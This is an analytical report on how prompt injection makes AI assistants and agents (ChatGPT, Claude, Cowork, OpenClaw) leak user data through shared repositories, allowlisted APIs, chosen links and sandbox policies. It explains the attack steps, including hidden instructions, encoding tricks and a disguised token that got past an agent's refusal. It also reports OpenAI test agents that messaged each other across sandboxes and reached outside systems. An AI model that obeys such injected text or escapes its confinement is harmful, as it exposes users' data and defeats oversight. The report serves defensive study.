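Programs often need packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. A container without internet access cannot download them from public collections, so OpenAI let its containers fetch them from an internal repository that used a product called Artifactory. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach this repository.

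Artifactory lets users attach note-like properties to a stored item. Each container held credentials for fetching packages. These credentials also let the container change some properties, according to ilSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*. Check Point's researchers set a property from one account and read it from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they could split longer data across several properties.

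An attacker could leave a command in one note and collect the result from another. They needed only an ordinary ChatGPT account and did not need a stolen password or their own server.

An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the victim's session received the attacker's instructions and the victim had connected an app that held something worth stealing. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways the instructions could reach the session: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instructions in its configuration.

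In Check Point's demonstration, the victim had connected Gmail and sent ChatGPT an unrelated request. In one turn, ChatGPT fetched the waiting command from the repository, searched the victim's mail, wrote the result back to the repository and answered the original request with a normal-looking reply. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) mentions one visible sign, a label reading "Talked to Gmail". It appeared after ChatGPT had accessed the mail, so an attentive user might have noticed the theft but could not have prevented it.

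ChatGPT also has an "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. According to eSecurity Planet, this setting should have triggered a request to use Gmail during an unrelated task, which would have looked suspicious. Requiring approval for the repository traffic would probably have helped less, because containers have ordinary reasons to contact a package repository.

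The model got the stolen mail through the Gmail connector and used the container only to pass it on. Check Point says Google Drive files, Microsoft Teams messages and GitHub code could have leaked the same way if the user had connected those services and the permissions allowed it. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the repository instance, and the channel no longer worked when the report came out.

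OpenAI's research models had also used Artifactory to communicate, without an outsider injecting any text. According to ilSoftware.it, OpenAI described the incident in August 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes left messages for each other as files in the internal repository. They then found ways to make Artifactory send requests for them, which gave them access to the internet and eventually to systems at Hugging Face. The agents exploited different flaws from the one Check Point reported, but in both cases sandboxes that could not contact each other directly could write to the same service.

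Sharing a container within one account can also expose data. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how one container formerly ran the code for every custom GPT a person used. A stranger's GPT could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

### An approved destination with an account for the attacker

Some sandboxes can make ordinary connections, but only to destinations on an allowlist. The allowlist for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, includes Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude. The API includes file storage, and anyone can open an account, including an attacker.

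PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the consequence in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork access to a folder and uploads a skill, as in PromptArmor's later attack on Microsoft's product of the same name. The skill is a Word document with the attacker's instructions in tiny white text on a white background. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the files with this skill, it follows the instructions and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's API, as The Decoder reports. The instructions include the key to the attacker's account, so the file ends up there.

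The allowlist permitted the connection because it went to Anthropic. It checked only the destination, not the key inside the request that determined whose account would receive the file. A gateway that inspected requests could reject every key except the user's own, which would keep the API available while blocking access to the attacker's account. The user would lose only the ability to work with several accounts from one sandbox.

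Researchers had found the same weakness in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in October 2025. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor as saying that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. Anthropic advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to local files with sensitive information, which is hard to follow in a product meant to work on users' files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic responded to the new findings by updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

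The Cowork attack required the user to upload a poisoned document. In March 2026, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed how an attack on Anthropic's main website could work without one. Oasis Security, where Luz leads research, called the attack Claudy Day. It would begin with a Google advertisement for Claude. Google checked only the domain in the advertisement's link, and pages on claude.com would redirect visitors to any address without checking it, so the advertisement could show Anthropic's real domain and still send people wherever the attacker wanted.

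The visitor would arrive at a new Claude chat with a prompt already filled in, part of it invisible. When they pressed Enter, Claude would search their earlier conversations for sensitive information, put it in a file and upload the file to the attacker's account through the API. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* stresses that this worked in a default session with no connectors, so an attacker could steal chat history even from someone who had never given Claude access to a mailbox or a folder.

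Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* says the company worked with Anthropic "to close the gap", but Anthropic had not finished when the findings came out. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* reported that Anthropic had fixed the invisible prompt and was still working on the upload route and the redirect. In a later report on Claude's desktop app, online by July 2026, Oasis Security still described the upload route as available on a default installation, with a different kind of link now delivering the instructions.

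Google Antigravity's default allowlist had an entry that is harder to justify, the request-logging service that PromptArmor exploited. The service shows developers exactly what a program sends, which makes it as useful for receiving stolen data as for debugging.

PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity began with a web page that posed as a guide to connecting with Oracle business software. Text one pixel high told the agent that a tool could help the user visualise their code. To use this tool, the agent had to open an address containing a summary, code samples and the user's cloud credentials.

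Google already treated such data theft as a known issue, so it paid no rewards for further reports. Removing the logging service from the list would have blocked this route with little effect on most users. Willison also suggests limiting the damage by giving programming agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Vendors can correct an allowlist or switch off a repository when someone reports a leak, but there are good reasons to expect more leaks. Butler Lampson set them out in 1973 in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He described a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner or anyone else. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

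Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. If the system blocks both, the program can still encode data in the amount it bills for its services, because the owner receives a copy of the bill.

File locks offer another route. If the operating system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the confined program can send a signal by either opening the file or leaving it closed. A second program can tell which by trying to write to the file. The confined program can also vary its load on the computer, which another program can detect as changes in its own speed. Lampson reserved the term "covert channels" for routes like this last one, which nobody intended for passing information at all.

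What these routes have in common is that the confined program can affect something that somebody else can observe. If the observer can distinguish $N$ different states, and makes $r$ observations per second, the channel carries at most

$$R = r \log_2 N$$

bits per second. A lock that is either open or closed has $N = 2$ and carries one bit each time. The rate falls to zero only when $N = 1$, which means that the observer sees the same thing whatever the program does. That is a much stricter condition than having no connection to the internet.

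A name lookup carries far more data than a lock. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, each name held up to 60 characters of output from a 64-character alphabet, so each lookup carried up to $60 \times \log_2 64 = 360$ bits, or 45 bytes. At that rate, a 300-character summary would take seven lookups and a 500-megabyte file about eleven million. By contrast, Anthropic's API accepts a file of that size in one upload, according to Hackread's *Study*.

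The narrower channel is often enough because a model can choose what to send. Check Point's doctor GPT needed to send only the patient's name and the conclusion, not the whole laboratory report. Conventional spyware needs rules, written in advance, for recognising valuable data, whereas an attacker can tell a model in one sentence to send whatever seems most sensitive.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. He considered this impractical because useful programs depend on others, so he proposed that a confined program could call an untrusted program only if that program was also confined. The resolver, the package repository and Anthropic's API do not meet this condition. Code in the sandbox can call all three, but the resolver passes names to outside servers, and the other two serve customers who should have no access to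 each other's data.

### What a sealed sandbox would hold, and what it would lose

A defender of sandboxes might reply that these companies did not seal theirs properly, and for the code inside, this is largely right. In a sandbox with no shared services, name lookup or secrets, the reported attacks could not have used the routes they did. An attacker would be left with faint signals such as the load on shared hardware, and reading those requires another program on the same machine and a lot of patience. Keeping secrets out is a stronger measure than closing routes, because it works even when the defender has overlooked one.

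Blocking public name lookup seems to have few drawbacks. Amazon said in its statement that sandboxes needed lookups for file storage, and its withdrawal of the first fix suggests that the change broke something. Yet Amazon stopped the leak a few months later. BeyondTrust does not explain how, but a resolver that answers only for a short list of approved names would keep file storage working and prevent queries from reaching the attacker's server.

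Doing without a shared package repository is more inconvenient. A vendor can install common packages in advance, and AgentCore's sandbox comes with more than 270 pieces of third-party software, which is enough for most data analysis. But a user who needs an unusual package, or a newer version of a common one, would have to wait for the vendor to add it. The vendor could instead keep the repository and make it read-only. That would have stopped the attack through notes in ChatGPT, but not every possible signal between containers. If the repository saves a copy of a package when someone first requests it, the speed of a second container's download can reveal whether another container has already requested that package. Giving each account a separate repository would remove that signal too, but would take more storage and upkeep.

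Keeping secrets out of a sandbox is the hardest condition to meet, because people use these sandboxes to work on their own data. A vendor can exclude passwords and files unrelated to the task. This would have protected the cloud credentials in the Antigravity demonstration, and tighter permissions would have kept most of a customer's data out of reach in AgentCore. Excluding unrelated data would not have helped the patient who asked the doctor GPT about laboratory results, because the GPT needed those private results to answer. According to BeyondTrust, Amazon's customers had also insisted on access to stored files from the sandbox.

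Sealing the sandbox also leaves the rest of the product unchanged. In the Gmail demonstration, the model read the mail through a connector, so even with a sealed sandbox it would have had both the mail and the attacker's instructions in its context. The attacker would have needed another way to send the data out, perhaps an image in the answer or a message sent through a different connector. To block those routes, a vendor has to restrict the model's other tools as well, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does. The user then loses some of the features that made the assistant useful for work on mail and files. Even with these restrictions, the developer of a doctor GPT could still make it give bad medical advice, because the advice reaches the user in the answer they asked for.

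## Link restrictions in ChatGPT and Claude: data leaves through the choice of page

ChatGPT and Claude can open web pages without running code in a sandbox. A tool on the vendor's servers fetches each page, and the website's owner can see which address it requested. Even a model that only reads pages therefore sends out a little information with every page it opens, and an attacker who has injected instructions can try to control that information.

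### ShadowLeak: inbox data inside an address

In June 2025, the network security company Radware told OpenAI about an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and then writes a report. If the user allows it, Deep Research also reads connected accounts such as Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how one email made Deep Research send out data from the rest of the inbox.

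The attacker's email appeared to be about a staff restructuring. It contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the user's other mail, add them to a URL and open it, supposedly to look the employee up in a company system. Nothing happened until the user asked Deep Research to search the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent then read both the genuine HR message and the attacker's email, and opened the URL with the employee's details in it. The attacker's server recorded the request.

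The agent refused early versions of the researchers' email. When it distrusted an address, it searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers learned which tool opened pages by asking the agent what tools it had and studying the reasoning it displayed. Naming this tool in the email worked some of the time, and it worked more often when the email also told the agent to keep trying because the connection was unreliable. Even then, the agent sometimes left out the personal data. The final version told the agent to encode the data first, as a security measure, and Radware reports that this worked every time. Radware's explanation is that the encoded data passed a later check because it looked like a harmless string of characters.

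Radware does not give the number of trials. The email it published matches the restructuring email that OpenAI later reproduced, which worked half the time in testing. Radware used several variants, so the two rates may be for different texts.

In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, where the company's own monitoring could have recorded the request. In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's servers, so it never passed through the victim's web gateway or the security software on their laptop, and nothing appeared on the screen. Radware recommends monitoring what agents do, and it was recruiting testers for a product that does this. Despite that commercial interest, it is right that network monitoring misses the request, because a company cannot inspect traffic between two servers it does not own.

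OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The attack was public by 18 September, when *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025) reported on it. Radware does not name any real victims.

### ZombieAgent: addresses that never change

OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it received them, even when it was told to add something. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, an Ars Technica article, explains that this blocked ShadowLeak because the model could no longer add data, such as a name, to a URL. An attacker could still supply a URL, but it would contain only what the attacker already knew.

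Researchers had found a gap in this kind of rule more than a year earlier. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, observed that ChatGPT would open an address only if it appeared in the prompt. He hid a list of addresses, one for each age band, in a long piece of program code and told ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. When someone pasted in the code, ChatGPT opened an unaltered address, and the request to his server revealed the user's age to within ten years. The user did not have to state their age, because a remark about finishing school was enough. A second version sent a postal code one digit at a time. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme classified the finding as not applicable.

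ChatGPT's check on images had a related weakness. OpenAI introduced the check in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) reports that the check accepted any address that had already appeared in the conversation, even in text that a plugin had returned. An attacker's page could therefore introduce an address and then have ChatGPT use it. Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that ChatGPT's Deep Research opened in 2025.

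On 26 September 2025, Radware reported *ZombieAgent*, an attack that got around the new rule. The attacker sends the user an email containing a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. When the user asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail, ChatGPT reads the email, finds the data the attacker wants and spells it out by opening the addresses one after another. No single request contains anything private, but the attacker can read the data from the order of the requests in the server's log.

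Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. The server could then identify a letter as the fourth, for example, regardless of when its request arrived. This takes more addresses, but an email has plenty of room for them.

Radware used the same method to collect email addresses from the victim's inbox. The attacker's server then sent the malicious email to each address, which would let the attack spread through an organisation. In another version, a shared file planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so that the leak continued in later conversations.

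OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, nearly twelve weeks after the report. According to the Ars Technica article, ChatGPT would then open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. Radware again does not name a victim.

### How much a choice of link can carry

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The formula for Lampson's confined program also applies here: a model that chooses among $N$ permitted links on each of $V$ visits sends the website's owner a total, in bits, of at most

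$$I = V \log_2 N.$$

With Radware's 37 links, each visit carries up to $\log_2 37 \approx 5.2$ bits, so a 20-character name takes 20 visits and up to 104 bits. A single DNS lookup in BeyondTrust's demonstration carried as much data as about 69 of these visits. To also mark the position of each of the 20 characters, the attacker would need $20 \times 37 = 740$ addresses.

Shortening the list of links slows the leak but does not stop it. A choice between two links still carries one bit per visit, so the attacker could send the same 104 bits in 105 visits. Even one bit can be damaging if it reveals whether a company's mail mentions a takeover or whether a user has a particular illness. A longer list speeds up the leak: with 4,096 links, each standing for a common word, the model can send a whole word, or 12 bits, with each visit.

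These figures are upper limits. The model may choose the wrong link or stop early, and names are partly predictable, so 20 letters of a real name contain less than 104 bits of new information. An attacker can still read a name without reaching these limits.

### The same gap in Claude's page-fetching tool

Anthropic designed its page-fetching tool to guard against this kind of theft. When the company offered the tool to outside developers in September 2025, its documentation said that Claude could not construct addresses itself, according to Willison in *Claude API*. In Anthropic's Claude chat, the tool could open exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced this restriction, so an injected instruction to add private data to an address failed however persuasive it was. Willison (2026) writes that the design had impressed him.

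Ayush Paul described an exception to the rule in July 2026. Claude could also follow links on any page it had already fetched. This let it read websites with several pages, but it also let a website's owner decide which addresses Claude was allowed to open next.

Paul built a website for a fictitious coffee shop. People who opened it in a browser saw an ordinary shop page. The server recognised Claude from the identifying label its tool sends with each request, and gave it a different page, which claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users before they could enter. To do so, Claude had to look up the user's name in an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Each link led to a page of links for the next letter.

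ZombieAgent needed a list prepared in advance, but Paul's server could create each page when Claude reached it. Each new address also contained all the letters chosen so far, so the last one held the complete name and the order of requests no longer mattered. Claude did not construct any of these addresses.

Claude keeps memories of a user's earlier conversations, and Paul extracted a name, a home city and an employer from them. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, a post by dyb on a personal blog, the user was Paul himself, and he had never told Claude where he came from. Claude inferred it from the name of a hackathon he had attended at school. Deleting a fact from memory may therefore not keep it private if the model can infer it from what remains.

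Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried up to 4.75 bits. dyb estimates about 30 visits for all three items, which could carry up to roughly 143 bits in total. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. Neither Willison nor dyb mentions a real victim.

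The technique also works for secrets that look like random characters. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a local reproduction in which an agent leaked an API key (a password that programs use) from its memory. The pages offered 37 links, and the agent took one to two seconds per character. But Tencent had instructed this agent to follow directions on web pages and complete verification steps, so the test is weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would comply. The article also promotes the lab's own scanning tool.

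A drawback of Anthropic's fix, as dyb points out, is that an assistant that cannot follow links cannot work through documentation or a list that continues on another page. He suggests letting it follow links on websites that the user names in the conversation. That would protect a user whose assistant found a malicious site in its search results, but not one who had asked it to look at the coffee shop's website.

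### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) describes how the company checks links and why it does not simply approve well-known websites. One reason is that many of them redirect visitors to other addresses, as claude.com did in the Claudy Day attack. The other is that a strict list would produce frequent warnings, which people learn to dismiss.

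Researchers had already exploited trusted domains in ChatGPT. *HackedGPT* (2025), by the security company Tenable, lists seven flaws and attack techniques that the company found in ChatGPT. One depended on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose domain ChatGPT always accepted. Bing gives every page in its results a tracking link that starts on Bing's domain and forwards the visitor to the page. ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself* explains how Tenable's researchers created a page for each letter, had Bing index the pages and collected the tracking links, which gave them an alphabet of links that ChatGPT accepted as safe. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a simpler weakness that Rehberger found. ChatGPT's trusted domains included a Microsoft domain on which anyone could rent storage and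 read the log of incoming requests.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address that the agent wants to open against an index of public web pages. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, builds this index without access to conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address that already existed on the public web, independently of the user's conversation, probably doesn't contain the user's private data.

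This is a strong defence against the attacks described so far. An address containing a particular employee's details, as in ShadowLeak, is very unlikely to be in the index. Paul's directory would also be hard to reproduce, because covering every combination of six characters would require $27^6$, or about 387 million, indexed pages.

An injected instruction could spell out data using only 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger points out that anyone with a large website or blog probably has that many already. With thousands of pages, the instruction could assign whole words to them. According to Rehberger, OpenAI's technical paper on the system acknowledges the attack with one page per letter. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks "through the URL itself", and the addresses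 in this attack contain nothing about the user.

Rehberger also worries that OpenAI's developers may not apply the check everywhere, since the Mac and iPhone apps lacked its predecessor. OpenAI says the check now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, where ShadowLeak took place, and navigation in its Atlas browser.

ChatGPT asks the user to approve some links before it opens them, including every link to a website that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. OpenAI gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's location. Opening it is useful, but it tells the search company that the user lives in London. Although a user can spot their own city in a link, one that stands for a single letter of their name would look harmless.

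### Rules that narrow the channel and rules that close it

A limit on the number of visits puts a ceiling on the leak. In 2024, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, according to Schwartzman, which would hold a 37-link alphabet to about 52 bits each time. Rehberger suggests that the agent should not visit the same address twice in a session, or that the system should store each response for a few minutes and reuse it. Either measure would prevent the model from spelling "Anna" with a single set of letters. The limit for 20 visits falls only slightly, however, to

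$$\log_2(37 \times 36 \times \dots \times 18) \approx 95 \text{ bits}.$$

An attacker would need a more complicated code to use that capacity, and Schwartzman found that ChatGPT made mistakes when he asked for one. He got around this by giving it a short program to run. Radware's use of a separate address for each position would also avoid repeat visits, but the list would be longer.

A monitor could instead look for suspicious patterns. dyb proposes watching for rapid requests to one website in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack but not one that used whole words. Inspecting each request by itself is weaker still. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically preview links and found that an attacker could get past such inspection by spreading data over several requests, though this made the attack much less reliable. Checks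 on the assistant's written answers missed 95% of the successful attacks even when the data was not spread out.

Two kinds of rule would remove the channel altogether. Under the first, the vendor would serve every page from a cache of saved copies, so the attacker's server would receive no request whichever page the model chose. OpenAI's index alone does not do this, because OpenAI uses it only to decide whether ChatGPT may contact the live website. The cache must also never fetch a missing page on demand, or the attacker could watch for those requests. Users would get older pages, without current prices or train times, a drawback OpenAI accepts in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting.

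Alternatively, the system could ensure that its visits do not depend on private data. The simplest way is to give an agent that browses the live web no access to memory, mail or files. If a task needs both the web and private data, a program could open a fixed list of pages before the model reads anything private, and allow no visits afterwards. The attacker's server would then receive the same requests whatever the inbox contained. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation similarly advised developers to use the page-fetching tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Blocking visits after the model reads private data would make connecting a mailbox to Deep Research much less useful, because the agent could not, for example, look up the website of an unfamiliar supplier mentioned in an email.

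## NVIDIA NemoClaw: an attack that stays within the sandbox's rules

The link restrictions in ChatGPT and Claude control which addresses a model may open. NemoClaw, a free software package from the chip maker NVIDIA, runs the agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox whose rules also control which programs may contact each address. In April 2026 the security company Lasso showed that an attacker could take credentials and other data out of this sandbox without breaking any of its rules.

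OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can run around the clock on its user's computer, write and execute code, and install whatever software a task requires. One programmer created it in November 2025. TechTarget's *Nvidia NemoClaw, JFrog shore up OpenClaw security* reports that its unrestricted access to users' machines soon caused problems, including a case where an agent tried to delete an entire inbox. NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026.

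### Which program may contact which address

NemoClaw places OpenClaw in a container and sends its network traffic through OpenShell, a gateway that runs outside the agent's process. NVIDIA stressed this separation at launch because an agent under an attacker's influence cannot switch off a control that runs somewhere else.

OpenShell blocks every connection that its policy does not list, and asks the operator whether to allow it. Each entry pairs a destination with the programs that may contact it. For example, an entry might let Git download code from GitHub and upload code to it, but a script that tried to contact GitHub without using Git would fail. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, OpenShell uses the operating system to identify the program making the connection, rather than relying on the name the program gives itself. It also computes a fingerprint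 of the program file on first use, and refuses the connection if someone later replaces the file.

For web traffic, an operator can have OpenShell decrypt each request and check its method (roughly, whether it reads or writes) and its path, the part of the address after the domain. Suppose program $b$ sends host $h$ a request with method $m$, path $p$ and content $x$. With this inspection turned on, OpenShell lets the request through if

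$$(b, h, m, p) \in R,$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted combinations. Without inspection, it checks only the program, the host and the port. The content $x$ does not appear in the condition, and neither does the reason for the request.

### Credentials in a pull request

In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) describes Lasso's two demonstrations. For the first, the researchers published a GitHub project described as a cryptocurrency price tracker, and a user asked OpenClaw to build a tracker from it. Pearl notes that the agent might also find such a project through its own search, but does not say how often.

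OpenClaw downloaded the project, whose introductory file included an instruction to run `npm install`. The program npm installs JavaScript packages, which can include a script that npm runs automatically after installation. OpenClaw ran the command, and npm ran the researchers' script.

The script read the file where OpenClaw stored its credentials and API keys as plain text. It then sent the contents to GitHub in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. The researchers owned the project, so they could read the pull request. The script used Git and GitHub's command-line tool, both of which NemoClaw's default policy allowed to contact GitHub.

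Opening a pull request requires a GitHub account, and the user might not have given the agent access to one. The researchers therefore put an access token for their own account in the script. GitHub, which scans uploaded code for exposed tokens, found the token and revoked it. OpenClaw also detected it and refused to run the script. The researchers then disguised the token and had the script restore it while running. OpenClaw ran this version and identified it as malicious only after the credentials had been sent out.

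The Claude Cowork attack had also used an approved destination and the attacker's own account there.

### A task that runs every few minutes

In the second demonstration, the user asked OpenClaw for help with a project and named an npm package that the researchers had published. The package's installation script copied itself to a temporary folder and registered a recurring task with OpenClaw's scheduler. Deleting the package would not have stopped the task.

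The script then tested which programs OpenShell allowed to contact which destinations. Node, which runs JavaScript, could contact the chat service Discord. Every few minutes, the task sent the last 30 lines of the sandbox's command history to the researchers' Discord server. It could have sent API keys and files the same way. The script also added an instruction to the file that defines how OpenClaw behaves. OpenClaw raised no alarm this time.

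Closing the Discord route would not have been enough, because the script was written to look for any open route. Pearl adds that an attacker could read OpenShell's log of network decisions from inside the sandbox and use it to choose better routes later.

Lasso ran both attacks on its own installation, and Pearl names no real victims. OpenShell enforced its policy correctly throughout, and the policy permitted every connection that carried data out. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that each allowed endpoint "is a potential data exfiltration path". The fingerprint check could confirm that the program contacting GitHub was the real Git, but Git uploads whatever the calling script supplies. Git was a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. A legitimate pull request uses the same program, host and method as the researchers' did, and differs only in its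 content and the project it goes to.

### Which part was prompt injection

Ordinary malicious software did most of the damage in these demonstrations. Once npm started the installation script, the script found the credentials and sent them out without using the model. The same package could have stolen credentials from a human developer who installed it.

Prompt injection played at most a small part in getting the script to run. In the first demonstration, the agent followed an instruction in a file written by an outsider, which fits the definition. But the user had asked it to use this project, and installing a project's packages is the normal way to begin. In the second, the user named the package, so the attacker needed no injected text. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* says injected text made the agent rewrite its own behaviour file. In Pearl's account,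 the installation script changed the file. Prompt injection began afterwards, when OpenClaw read the altered file.

The two problems need different defences. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages and files may still install a malicious package, because the user wants a package installed. Checks on the agent's tool calls also miss much of what a script does. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a scanner in NemoClaw that checks the agent's own writes to its memory or workspace for 14 patterns of secrets. NVIDIA acknowledges that a program writing directly to the disk bypasses the scanner.

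Developers can already defend against malicious packages by pinning the versions they use, scanning packages before installing them, or restricting the agent to a vetted internal collection. They can also stop npm from running installation scripts. TechTalks calls this step necessary but shallow, because other languages have their own installation hooks. A package can also do its damage later, when the finished project calls its code.

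A stronger measure is to install and test unfamiliar packages in a second sandbox that contains no secrets and has no outbound connections after the download. NVIDIA similarly recommends compiling code in a separate container and copying the results back. But the copied files may still be malicious, so someone has to check them before they run with access to the user's data.

Agents make the old problem worse because they install packages with less scrutiny. An agent can find, download and run an unknown project with a strange setup script within one task, where a developer might hesitate. OpenClaw's first refusal shows that a model can sometimes provide that scrutiny itself, but the researchers got past it by disguising just one token.

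### Instructions that outlast the session

The second script changed a file called SOUL.md. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, this file holds the agent's personality, tone and behavioural rules, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. One added sentence can therefore influence every later task, even after the user has deleted the package and stopped the recurring task. Pearl suggests that such a sentence could make the agent prefer the attacker's packages or tell the user that a compromised environment is secure.

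An instruction in SOUL.md also carries more authority than one in a web page. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, a web page belongs to $C_{\text{env},t}$. SOUL.md contains the agent's standing rules, so the model is likely to treat its text more like the developer's instructions, $C_{\text{sys-dev}}$. Training a model to prioritize sources with more authority could therefore make it more likely to follow an attacker's instruction in SOUL.md.

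Radware's ZombieAgent attack persisted through ChatGPT's memory in much the same way, but without malicious software. The model wrote the memories itself, so asking the user to approve each one could have exposed the attack. In NemoClaw, a script edited the file, so an approval request triggered only by the model's own writes would not have appeared.

Rebuilding the sandbox may not remove the instruction. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, rebuilds since version 0.0.131 transfer the agent's entire home folder and workspace. NemoClaw stops the transfer if it finds credentials or if the files fail its inspection, but a sentence recommending a certain package contains no credentials and may look like an ordinary preference. NVIDIA advises users who suspect a compromise to recreate the sandbox from trusted files, but this doesn't help users who haven't noticed the attack.

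The more direct remedy is to make such files read-only. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* said that the agent could write to its own configuration folder by default, and recommended locking the folder for assistants that run continuously and handle sensitive work. If the lock had included the workspace, the script could not have changed SOUL.md. But Pearl told TechTalks that many users want an agent that updates its own instructions when they correct it, and having to make each change from outside the sandbox would slow them down.

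### NVIDIA's reply and the case for the sandbox

Lasso reported its findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA replied that they were outside the scope of its vulnerability programme, because NemoClaw uses OpenShell "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl argues that NemoClaw did not limit the impact of these attacks.

NVIDIA is right about the computer outside the sandbox, which neither attack reached. Pearl conceded to TechTalks that without the sandbox, the first attack would have led directly to a full compromise of the machine. On a developer's computer, that could expose cloud credentials, browser cookies and login keys for other servers. TechTalks counts more than 30 known vulnerabilities in code editors and programming agents that run without a sandbox. In one of them, an injection into the editor Cursor led to code running on the user's system.

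David C and Willison both recommend limiting an agent's authority because an attack will sometimes succeed, and the limits reduce what the attacker gains. NemoClaw's limits protected the host well but gave poor protection to the data the user had put in the sandbox.

Lasso's tests also had conditions that favoured the attacker. NemoClaw was alpha software, and NVIDIA told users not to run it in production. Before the attacks would work, the researchers had to make four changes:

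- They added OpenAI's address to the policy so that OpenClaw could use their OpenAI key.
- They allowed Node to contact Discord, because the Discord entry listed no programs and so did not work.
- They allowed Node to contact npm's package collection, because the policy gave the wrong location for the program.
- They installed GitHub's command-line tool, which the policy permitted but the sandbox did not include.

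NemoClaw as NVIDIA shipped it would therefore not have let either demonstration run as described. Pearl answers that these were gaps in an unfinished product and that normal users would have filled them too. Later versions had already closed three of the four gaps when Lasso published. Pearl's defence is fair for the second, third and fourth changes, which restored functions that NVIDIA meant to offer.

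The first change is more questionable, because it affected what an attacker could steal. NVIDIA's current documentation lists giving the agent direct access to a model provider as a common mistake, since it bypasses the setup that keeps the provider's key outside the sandbox. Lasso sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in Pearl's conclusion that sandboxes need an additional check on whether outgoing data fits the user's request, but the demonstrations don't depend on that conclusion.

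### What tighter settings would have changed

A narrower GitHub rule could have stopped the first attack. The agent needed to read other people's projects but write only to the user's own. OpenShell can restrict both methods and paths, so an operator could in principle allow reading everywhere and writing only to named projects. A pull request to the researchers' project would then have failed. But the operator would have to update the rule whenever the user starts or joins a project.

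This would have helped less against the second attack, which used Discord. A user who never connects OpenClaw to Discord can block it without losing anything, but someone who talks to the agent through Discord needs that route open. An operator has to narrow every permitted route, because the script can work through any one that accepts arbitrary data.

Keeping secrets outside the sandbox would have made the first theft much less valuable. In later versions of NemoClaw, OpenShell holds the keys for supported model providers and the agent receives only a placeholder. NVIDIA explains that OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes out to that provider. An attacker who copies the configuration file gets the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere. Malicious code in the sandbox might still use the key through OpenShell and run up a bill, but it could not steal the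 key itself.

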